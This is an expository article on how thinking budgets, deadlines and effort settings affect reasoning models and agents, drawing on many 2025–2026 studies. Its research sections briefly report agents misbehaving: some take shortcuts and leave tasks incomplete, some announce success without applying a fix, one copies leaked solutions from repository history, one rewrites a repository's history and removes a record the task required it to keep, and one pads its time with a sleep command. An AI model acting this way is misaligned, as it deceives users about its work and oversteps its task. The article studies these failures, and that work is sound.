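If accuracy falls under a tighter limit, the model may have decided badly, or it may have reached the limit before deciding. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) separates these possibilities with competing-risks analysis. Medical statisticians use this method when patients may die of one of several causes or still be alive when the study ends. Here, a reasoning trace may finish with a right answer, finish with a wrong one, or still be running at the limit.

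Let $T$ be the number of tokens at which a trace would finish if nothing stopped it. With a budget of $B$ tokens, the probabilities of the three outcomes are

$$R(B)=\Pr(T\le B,\ \text{right}),\qquad W(B)=\Pr(T\le B,\ \text{wrong}),\qquad U(B)=\Pr(T>B)$$

and they add up to 1. They follow from two rates. Among traces still running at token $t$, $h_R(t)$ is the rate at which they finish with a right answer and $h_W(t)$ the rate at which they finish with a wrong one. Then

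$$U(B)=\exp\left(-\int_0^B \big[h_R(t)+h_W(t)\big]\,dt\right),\qquad W(B)=\int_0^B h_W(t)\,U(t)\,dt$$

and the formula for $R(B)$ is the same as for $W(B)$, with $h_R$ in place of $h_W$.

The same model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or run out of tokens before answering. Jiang and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$, which is 97. One run gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens. Another calculated a remainder as 13 instead of 33, rejected 97 because of it, and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing primes when it reached the cap of 4,096 tokens. A cap of 3,000 would have stopped the second run before it answered, so that run would also have counted as unfinished.

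The invented figures below show what happens to 100 traces under different limits. The model is told about the limit only in the last row.

| Limit in tokens | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Share right among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000, hidden | 80 | 15 | 5 | 84% |
| 4,000, hidden | 60 | 8 | 32 | 88% |
| 2,000, hidden | 35 | 3 | 62 | 92% |
| 4,000, and the model hurries | 70 | 25 | 5 | 74% |

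Lowering the hidden cap from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens reduces accuracy from 80% to 60% but adds no wrong answers. It removes seven, because those traces no longer finish. $W(B)$, the wrong answers given within $B$ tokens, can't increase when a hidden cap is lowered, and this gives a test for haste. If a model gives more wrong answers in its first 4,000 tokens when it knows about a 4,000-token limit than when it knows of no limit, then knowing about the limit has changed how it decides.

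Haste can still be worthwhile. In the last row, the model finishes 27 traces that the hidden cap would have cut off, 10 with right answers and 17 with wrong ones. This helps in an exam that does not penalise wrong answers, but does harm where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

### Context anxiety

The best-known report of a model hurrying is *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition reported that as Sonnet 4.5 approached the end of its context window, the maximum amount of text it can work with at once, it began to summarise its progress and settled on fixes more readily. It also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete when it seemed to expect the window to end soon, even if there was plenty of room. Its estimates of the remaining space were very precise but consistently too low.

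Cognition called this context anxiety, though the term describes only how the model behaves. Reminders at the start of the prompt were not enough to prevent it, so the company added more at the end. Cognition also switched on a million-token window but let the agent use only 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. The agent's sessions could still run long, which suggests that the apparent shortage of space caused the shortcuts. But Cognition does not report how often the shortcuts occurred with either window.

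Anthropic saw the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. According to its post about building long-running coding agents, summarising the earlier conversation was not enough, so an engineer had to clear the context window and hand the work to a fresh agent with written notes. Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", so the engineer dropped these resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how workarounds go out of date as models improve.

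What has happened since is less clear. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists early stopping in long agent prompts as a topic in its guidance for Claude Haiku 5.5. Context anxiety could be the cause, but agents can stop early for other reasons, such as misjudging whether the task is complete. There seem to be no published rates for Anthropic's 2026 models.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured context anxiety in six models from 2025. The models had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. The researchers report that all the puzzles fitted well within the models' token limits. A panel of language models looked for traces that described the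 task as too long or too complex to complete, and the researchers counted a failure as context anxiety when the model gave up for that reason.

| Model | Failures in which the model gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. Models overestimated by about 24% when they had shown context anxiety and underestimated by 19% when they had not. Among runs of the same model with the same number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the trace showed anxiety. Correct answers in these traces were also 54% longer.

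This does not show that the worry caused the errors. A model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may both express worry about the length and fail. Part of the accuracy gap also follows from the definition, since a model that gives up cannot have solved the puzzle.

Igbinedion and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct traces that showed no sign of anxiety, taken from puzzles with even numbers of disks. On seven-disk puzzles, which it had not seen in training, detected anxiety fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. On five-disk puzzles, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. When the model was instead trained on all correct traces, including anxious ones, its accuracy on five-disk puzzles fell to 46.7%. Each figure comes from only 30 puzzles, so the five-disk gain is a difference of two puzzles. The gap between the two training methods is eleven puzzles.

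A model that gives up like this stops without producing a solution, whereas Kotov's player makes a rash move. Sonnet 4.5's shortcuts in Devin are closer to Kotov's account.

### Missed deadlines

In experiments with explicit deadlines, models more often fail to speed up enough. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer in 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. In one condition the agents learned the limit only at the start, and in the other they also saw the seconds remaining at every turn.

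With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version then used in ChatGPT, the agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they knew only the time limit, and in 97 of 300 when they also saw a countdown. They accepted offers more readily with the countdown, but it did not seem to push them into bad deals, since the offers had almost the same combined value for the two sides as without it. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a length of time, at least 98% of negotiations ended in a deal, so the agents could negotiate under a limit that they could count.

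Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the countdown with a short, identical message at every turn, telling the agent that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency. Agents made even more deals with this message than with the countdown, although it did not include the time remaining. So part of the agents' problem was that they did not become more willing to settle when time was short.

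The effects of other prompts varied by model. Telling the agents to estimate the elapsed time before each action raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, above the 23.7% it reached with a countdown. The same instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's rate from 16.3% to 14.3%, while a countdown raised it to 35.3%. Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest much less than the countdown did, and it did not help GPT-5-mini.

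Reasoning can use up the time a model has to negotiate. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 tokens of thought per message, which left time for only a few messages. Without a countdown, it reached no deals, compared with a deal rate of 31.3% with reasoning off.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, tested deadlines on ordinary reasoning questions. They measured how long a model took without a limit, then gave it three quarters of that time and a tool that reported the seconds elapsed. They published the share of answers that arrived on time and the share that were right, counting late answers as wrong. The difference between the two is the share that arrived on time but were wrong. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of answers that were right, on time but wrong, and late, in that order.

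| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 / 0 / 67 | 33 / 10 / 57 | 74 / 1 / 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30 / 3 / 67 | 44 / 4 / 52 | 34 / 0 / 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 / 3 / 70 | 20 / 16 / 64 | 42 / 6 / 52 |
| TimelyLM-8B (Qwen3-8B trained to keep time) | 33 / 20 / 47 | 36 / 16 / 48 | 52 / 4 / 44 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 failed mostly by answering late, and rarely by making a wrong decision within the time limit. DeepSeek-V3.2 used the timer on every question but was still late on two thirds of the AIME problems, so checking the time did not make it finish sooner. GPT-5.1 used the timer on only 8% of the GPQA and MATH questions.

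Ma and colleagues instead attribute GPT-5.1's losses to time limits that force it into extremely short reasoning. This may be true at their larger budgets, but at the tightest budget most of the loss came from late answers.

### Training models to keep to a budget

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward speed, so it does little to teach a model to account for time. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) shows this in a toy problem. A simple program chooses among five levels of thinking before each task, and the higher levels are slower but more accurate. When thinking took no time during training, the program learned to choose the slowest level almost always. It then missed 79% of its deadlines in a test where thinking did take time. A program trained with realistic thinking times chose the slowest level for 21% of tasks and missed no deadlines.

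Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with stated budgets of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They rewarded one version only for right answers within the budget. They rewarded two others for any right answer, but capped their output during training at 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. In the test, every model could write up to 32,768 tokens, so an answer could be right but over budget.

| Training | Right at any length | Right within 1,000 tokens | Tokens used, budget of 1,000 | Tokens used, budget of 8,000 |
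|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 40.7% | 0.0% | 7,554 | 8,977 |
| Right answers, cap of 16,000 | 78.2% | 3.7% | 5,120 | 5,599 |
| Right answers, cap of 8,000 | 78.6% | 28.4% | 1,892 | 2,413 |
| Right answers within the budget | 76.5% | 73.3% | 421 | 1,409 |

The first two columns show tests with a stated budget of 1,000 tokens. The original model used only 16% fewer tokens than with a budget eight times larger. The version trained on right answers with a cap of 8,000 tokens solved most of the problems, but in half of all cases it reached the right answer only after exceeding the budget. Rewarding answers within the budget eliminated most of these late answers and lowered overall accuracy by only about two points. So a model can learn to answer much sooner with little loss of accuracy, at least on problems it can already solve.

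*Timely Machine* found that meeting more deadlines came with more wrong answers on hard problems. In its table of deadlines, TimelyLM-8B answered on time more often than Qwen3-8B on all three tests. On MATH and GPQA, it gave more right answers and no more wrong ones. But on AIME, right answers rose only from 27% to 33%, while wrong answers rose from 3% to 20%, so most of the additional on-time answers were wrong, as in the invented example of a model that hurries.

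The reward may have encouraged this. A late answer earned nothing, but a wrong answer on time earned a fixed amount, so guessing was better than missing the deadline. A right answer earned more, with a bonus for using more of the available time, which should discourage finishing too early. TimelyLM-8B had also learned from a million examples written by a larger model, which may account for some of its gains on the other tests.

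### Whether agents know how much they need

To pace itself, an agent has to know how much work remains as well as how much time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three current agents on 222 tasks, including programming, office work and research. Each agent was asked to work for the whole of a set period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time. In separate runs, the agents forecast how long a task would take them and then did it without a time limit.

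| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in working time when asked to work 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical factor by which forecasts missed | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over on 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. In one run where it was asked to take 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes. Astra kept time far better, but in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command.

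The agent was asked to work for a set period, which is not quite the same as having a deadline, but the results still give a rough idea of how much a short allowance lowers scores. Astra scored the same with the shortest and longest requests on 64% of tasks, and higher with the longest on 23%. Each agent attempted each task only once per duration, so some of these differences will be due to chance.

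Agents can estimate well how much time has passed when their transcript contains timestamps. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed these and other time cues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. This supports the idea that agents read the time from the transcript.

Models tend to underestimate how much work remains. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded five models working without a limit in four settings: box-pushing puzzles, web search, software repair and warehouse management. They then replayed each run, stopping at every turn to ask the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the ranges were more often too low than too high.

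The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and often declared the task impossible only in the last fifth. This could explain some missed deadlines, because a model that predicts it will finish soon has no reason to hurry or ask for more time. But Lin and colleagues collected these predictions from replays, so the results don't show how a model behaves when it is really running out of budget.

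The low estimates in *BAGEN* and the high forecasts in *AgentTime* are compatible. *BAGEN* mainly tests estimates of token use made during a task, while *AgentTime* mainly tests estimates of minutes made before the task starts, and they tested different models. A model that underestimates its needs is likely to exceed its budget, while one that overestimates them may skip steps or give up.

### Haste or insensitivity to deadlines

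Models sometimes decide rashly when their budget runs short, but there is much more evidence that they fail to adjust to the limit. Untrained Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 all failed mainly by finishing late, and Fable 5.1 changed its pace little when asked to. The clearest signs of haste are Sonnet 4.5's shortcuts and the wrong answers that TimelyLM-8B gave on AIME after it was trained to keep time. Models may hurry more often if developers reward answers that arrive on time without checking how many are wrong.

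The same model can also fail in different ways. Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work too early in Devin, but in the negotiations it reached a deal before the deadline at most 3.7% of the time, even with a countdown. It may simply have been a poor negotiator in that task, since it did badly at every reasoning setting.

None of these studies looked for Kotov's whole pattern. To test whether a shortage of time causes rash choices, researchers could start each run from the same unfinished trace and change only the number of remaining tokens shown to the model, for example 500 in some runs and 50,000 in others, while keeping the real limit fixed. If the model gave more wrong answers when it saw the low count, and those answers had not appeared earlier in the trace, the apparent shortage would have caused the rash decisions. Cognition's oversized window was an informal version of this experiment.

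## What long deliberation does to agents that act

A model that answers a question can revise its answer any number of times before anyone sees it. An agent can also check whether it is right by acting and seeing the results, but acting gives it more ways to do damage.

An agent can test its guesses, while a model that can only write has to choose between thinking further and stopping. Suppose an agent is repairing a program that crashes on some dates, and after some reasoning it sees a 70% chance that leap years are the cause. Another 5,000 tokens of thought might raise that to 80%. Running the program with the date set to 29 February would take a second and show whether that date triggers the crash.

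An agent's actions change what it sees next. If it edits the wrong function, the next test may fail because of that edit, and the agent may spend the following steps investigating a fault it caused. Software can delete a wrong line from a trace, and a backup can restore an edited file, but the agent cannot take back an email it has sent. Longer deliberation is therefore most useful before an action the agent cannot undo, and least useful when a quick, harmless test would answer the question.

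### Planning in place of acting

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how software agents choose between thinking and acting. They collected about 4,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix real problems reported on GitHub. The models included OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and several that do not write long traces. All worked in the same framework, which let them run commands, edit files and see the results.

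By overthinking, Cuadron and colleagues mean relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking or using feedback. The agent need not have held a right answer first, so this is a different thing from harmful overthinking. They describe three patterns:

- In analysis paralysis, the agent writes increasingly elaborate plans and carries out little of them.
- In rogue actions, the agent meets an error and then issues several dependent actions in one step, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
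- In premature disengagement, the agent ends the task because its reasoning predicts that the fix will work, or that no fix is possible, without checking.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each run and scored it from 0 to 10, without being told whether the fix had succeeded. Under the scoring instructions, ignoring feedback earns a higher score than wasting time. An agent that applies the same failed fix three times scores 0 because it waits for the result each time, while one that announces success without applying its fix scores 10. Four experts also scored 20 of the runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

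Each extra point on the scale was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among other models. Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average, compared with 2.2 for the others.

The scores also helped pick out good runs. With o1 at low effort, a single run fixed 21.0% of the problems. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each problem and kept the run with the lower score, it fixed 27.3%. The two runs cost $800 in total, while one run at high effort cost $1,400 and fixed 29.1%. With three low-effort runs, the success rate rose to 30.3% and the total cost to $1,200. These costs do not seem to include the scoring.

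### Whether the score separates cause from difficulty

The correlation between scores and failure seems to be based on the averages of different models, and weak models could both have high scores and fail often. The small versions of R1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, had an average score of 6.7. They would probably fix fewer bugs than a large model no matter how they divided their time between planning and acting.

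Choosing between two runs on the same problem controls for difficulty, but confusion could still cause both a high overthinking score and a failed fix. The scoring also counts ending a task without checking the fix as overthinking, and an agent that does this has often failed already. The score can therefore help choose a run even if planning did no harm.

Cuadron and colleagues directly varied the amount of thinking in only one comparison, and the result went against a simple reading of their title. At high effort, o1 fixed more problems than at low effort and made better use of feedback, with a lower average overthinking score (2.43 compared with 2.77). In the text, they put the low-effort score 35% higher, but these averages give 14%.

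The way a model calls its tools mattered much more. When o1 at high effort could use its built-in format for tool calls instead of writing them as ordinary text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. An awkward interface may have caused both the failures and some of the behaviour the judge scored as overthinking. On a separate test of tool use over several turns, the same change raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, so the format may not explain all of the first gain.

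To isolate the harm from planning, researchers could copy an agent's state partway through a task, make some copies run a test immediately, and let the others keep planning. This would be the agent equivalent of branching from a fixed point in a trace.

### Puzzles on which models think less as problems get harder

A 2025 dispute concerned the opposite failure, in which models seem to stop thinking too soon. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The researchers took 25 samples at each size.

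On small puzzles, models without a long reasoning trace did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones. Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but they started to write less near the size at which they began to fail, while most were still far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. This drop in length was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help, so the difficulty seemed to lie in carrying out the steps.

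The traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet also contained ordinary overthinking. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found correct solutions late, after exploring many wrong ones.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the test. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models scored zero for not finding one. In the Tower of Hanoi, models had to list every move, and some wrote that they were stopping to keep the list short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

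The objection to River Crossing is decisive for the larger puzzles, but the objection about length is weaker. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so the 255 moves for eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they reached their token limits. Writing the program shows that a model has learned a well-known method, but not that it can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. The program test also involved few trials.

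Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, separated these problems by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length was not the whole cause. It also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too hard for it. On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, it solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

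The accumulating errors described earlier could explain some of the collapse. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, point out that a model that gets 99.99% of moves right has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks. By the same arithmetic, though, it would complete eight disks 97% of the time. Its accuracy per move would have to fall to about 99% for that rate to drop to 8%.

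### What tools changed

Khan and colleagues let models write and run Python code. Without it, OpenAI's o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, the model solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan and, when the simulation failed, switched to a method that worked.

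GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tool and solved the smaller puzzles with it. On the puzzle with 20 pairs, it used Python to carry out a faulty plan and never checked the result, while the other model benefited from using the tool to test its guesses. These records cover only a few conversations, so they show that the reversal can happen but not how often.

Other tools do not help in the same way. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, both without long reasoning traces, to a Tower of Hanoi program that accepted one move at a time, blocked illegal moves and showed the position after each legal one. The models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, because they kept returning to earlier positions and often repeated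 the moves they had made there. In the study by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro that took turns got stuck in similar loops with as few as four disks.

A Python program carries out the whole plan, while a tool that makes one move at a time leaves the model to choose every step. Feedback after each move shows the model where the disks are, but not whether it is getting closer to the goal. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact puzzle size at which the models failed is uncertain.

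Newer models fail at higher levels of difficulty than older ones. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on nine puzzles, each at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro was reliable up to the fifth or sixth level on most of them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke down between the first and third on puzzles with many constraints or steps. Models also don't always reason less as problems get harder. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 was almost always right on a set of simple tasks, and its reasoning grew in proportion to the size of the task. But the older models had begun to write less at the sizes where they failed, and GPT-5.2 never reached such a size, so this result doesn't show whether it would do the same.

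### Whether long runs fail less consistently

An agent's accuracy does not show whether it makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models at least 30 times on most questions and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

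Suppose two agents each try to fix ten bugs many times. A fix scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the error is the score's squared distance from 1. For a bug that an agent fixes with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and their sum is $1-p$. The table gives averages over the ten bugs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always fixes the same five bugs, never the rest | Fixes every bug in half of its runs |
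| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Squared bias | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 50% |
| Bugs fixed at least once in three runs | 5 | 8.75 on average |

Running the agent again helps only with B, and it isn't an option when each attempt makes an irreversible change. B's failures are also harder to predict.

For a single bug, error-incoherence equals the success rate $p$. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 99%, because its rare failures depart from what it normally does. This makes the measure most informative for comparing runs with similar accuracy.

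Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, and some of these models on software tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on questions that took longer, but those questions were also harder. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length, or at the median number of actions for software tasks. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors were substantially less consistent in the longer half.

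Confusion could again explain both the length and the inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues assigned larger reasoning budgets on the science questions, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If extra length by itself made models erratic, larger budgets should have raised error-incoherence. They suggest that larger budgets may give models more chances to backtrack and correct errors.

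Averaging several answers also made o4-mini more consistent, but an agent usually cannot reset the world and average its actions. Hägele and colleagues argue that random errors build up over a run unless something corrects them. They expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks all have a known right result, so they are extrapolating to much more open-ended work.

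### The same agent at different effort settings

On tests where the environment waits for the agent, the strongest models of 2026 show no clear decline in scores as effort rises. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the partly agentic Artificial Analysis index, given earlier, are one example. Where scores fall, most of the drops are small.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at several effort settings on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, losing eight and gaining five. If each of those 13 tasks were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. Each agent ran only once per task and setting. In a further test with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.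 The paper also cites an earlier comparison, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks, the project's history sometimes still contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so part of the apparent benefit of more effort may have come from copying.

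Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, whether or not they solved the task. More checking does not help if the agent checks the wrong thing. The model GLM-5.2 passed a task to clean up a code repository at lower effort. At maximum effort, it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history, which removed a record the task required it to keep.

Agents were no faster with reasoning turned off. On tasks that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, the agent made an average of 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost more than four times as much.

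Higher effort mostly helped in two other tests. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents train other language models, GPT-5.1 Codex-Max did best at medium effort. At high effort, it used almost twice as many tokens and had to condense its earlier work more often to fit its context window. The researchers think this explains the lower score. Its successor, GPT-5.3 Codex, did better at high effort than at medium. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 both completed more tasks with more reasoning.

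### When the world does not wait

The clearest case of a decline in a current model comes from a game that keeps running while the model thinks. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three models on League of Legends, in which players control characters who fight, gather resources and attack enemy buildings. The models saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. Each model attempted 36 tasks, such as reaching a certain level within nine minutes, once per setting. Two experienced human players between them completed all 36.

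| Model | Tasks completed at low / medium / high effort | Average seconds per response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 / 9 / 6 | 7.5 / 8.4 / 16.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 / 4 / 4 | 8.9 / 11.4 / 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2 / 1 / 0 | 2.8 / 3.1 / 4.7 |

At high effort, Astra took more than twice as long per response as at low effort, so it had 27 turns per task instead of 44. The game also had more time to change between screenshots. These delays could plausibly explain its lower score even if its reasoning was no worse. But the scores differ by three tasks, and Yu notes that the experiment does not isolate the effect of delay. Researchers could isolate it by pausing the game while the model thinks and comparing the same effort settings again.

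DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash responded fastest but did worst. In one recorded game, it repeatedly clicked in the wrong places and spent many of its turns stuck in the game's shop.

In one of Astra's runs at medium effort, its character had to kill a small monster and then destroy an enemy tower. Astra received a screenshot of the fight and took 145 seconds to respond. In that time the character killed the monster, died and returned to its base. Astra then clicked where the fight had been. The next screenshot showed a warning over that spot that the player was inactive.

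## How much thinking to allow, and when to stop it

How long a model should think depends on what is at stake as well as on how hard the question is. In a game that keeps running while the model thinks, a 145-second delay can do more damage than a bad click, but the same delay may be well justified before an irreversible payment.

### The value of another thousand tokens

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a general rule for this in 1991. They treated each piece of thinking as an action with a benefit and a cost, where the benefit is the improvement it should bring to the choice that follows. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the rule to language models. The value of a computation $c$ is

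$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}[U(\text{best action after } c)] - U(\text{best action now}) - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $U$ is the expected value of an action. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. A computation that can't change the choice has no benefit, even if it makes the agent more certain.

For a model answering a question, let $s_t$ be stop-now accuracy after $t$ tokens, $V$ the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer, and $p$ the cost of a token, including any cost of delay. The model should continue if, for some number of further tokens $k$,

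$$V\,\big(\mathbb{E}[s_{t+k}] - s_t\big) > p\,k$$

The stopping rule has to consider longer continuations as well as the next few tokens, because those tokens may set up a calculation that helps only once the model finishes it.

Suppose an agent's tokens cost $10 per million, and its accuracy on a certain kind of choice changes as it thinks, as shown in the invented table below. In one case, it is choosing which of two functions to test first, and a wrong guess wastes 50 cents of computing. In the other, it is choosing which account should receive $200, and it can't reverse the payment.

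| Tokens so far | Accuracy | Cost of going on to the next row | Worth of the change in accuracy: test | Worth of the change in accuracy: payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | $0.01 | $0.05 | $20 |
| 2,000 | 80% | $0.02 | $0.03 | $12 |
| 4,000 | 86% | $0.04 | $0.015 | $6 |
| 8,000 | 89% | $0.08 | $0.005 | $2 |
| 16,000 | 90% | $0.16 | -$0.005 | -$2 |
| 32,000 | 89% | | | |

The agent should stop after 4,000 tokens when choosing a test and after 16,000 when choosing an account. Higher stakes justify more thinking only while accuracy is still rising. Past 16,000 tokens, extra thinking does more harm when the payment is more important.

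Even at 16,000 tokens, the best point to stop thinking, the agent has a one in ten chance of losing $200, an expected loss of $20. If a person could reliably check the account for $5, the agent should ask for that check before acting.

### What each kind of limit could achieve

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues compared three ways to limit thinking. Routing selects either full thinking or none before the model starts. A cap sets a maximum number of tokens for the question. Early exit monitors the trace to determine when to end it.

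The first step was to measure how much each model overthinks. The overthinking ratio is the share of a trace's tokens that come after its best point, and accuracy degradation is the accuracy lost between that point and the end. The six models differ greatly on both measures, though the benchmark averages given earlier don't show it.

| Model | Average thinking tokens | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation, in points |
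|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4,963 | 41.1% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10,970 | 70.5% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 10,031 | 74.4% | 5.6 |
| R1, 7B version | 8,548 | 66.7% | 13.4 |
| R1, 14B version | 7,576 | 64.8% | 9.5 |
| R1, 32B version | 7,598 | 68.6% | 8.9 |

Qwen3-30B generated a larger share of its tokens after the best point than any other model, but lost the least accuracy. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between this share and the accuracy lost was slightly negative (-0.33). A developer who sees a lot of surplus thinking can expect to save money by cutting it, but won't necessarily gain accuracy.

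The researchers then calculated the best result possible with each kind of limit if every decision were correct. The score with full thinking was 72.3%.

| Kind of limit | Highest possible accuracy | Token budget needed to match full thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 73% | 71% |
| A separate cap for each question | 76% | 35% |
| Early exit from each trace | 81% | 14% |

Early exit was certain to do at least as well as caps, and caps at least as well as routing, because early exit can copy any cap, and a cap of zero or a very high cap does the same as routing. The sizes of the gaps are informative, but hindsight and luck inflate the figure for early exit most. The oracle that Zhou, Rong and Lin tested on mathematics gained only about two points.

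Guan and colleagues also tested one public method of each of the three kinds, and all fell below these ceilings. ThinkBrake, the early-exit method, stops the reasoning when the token that closes the thinking block is nearly as probable as the most likely alternative.

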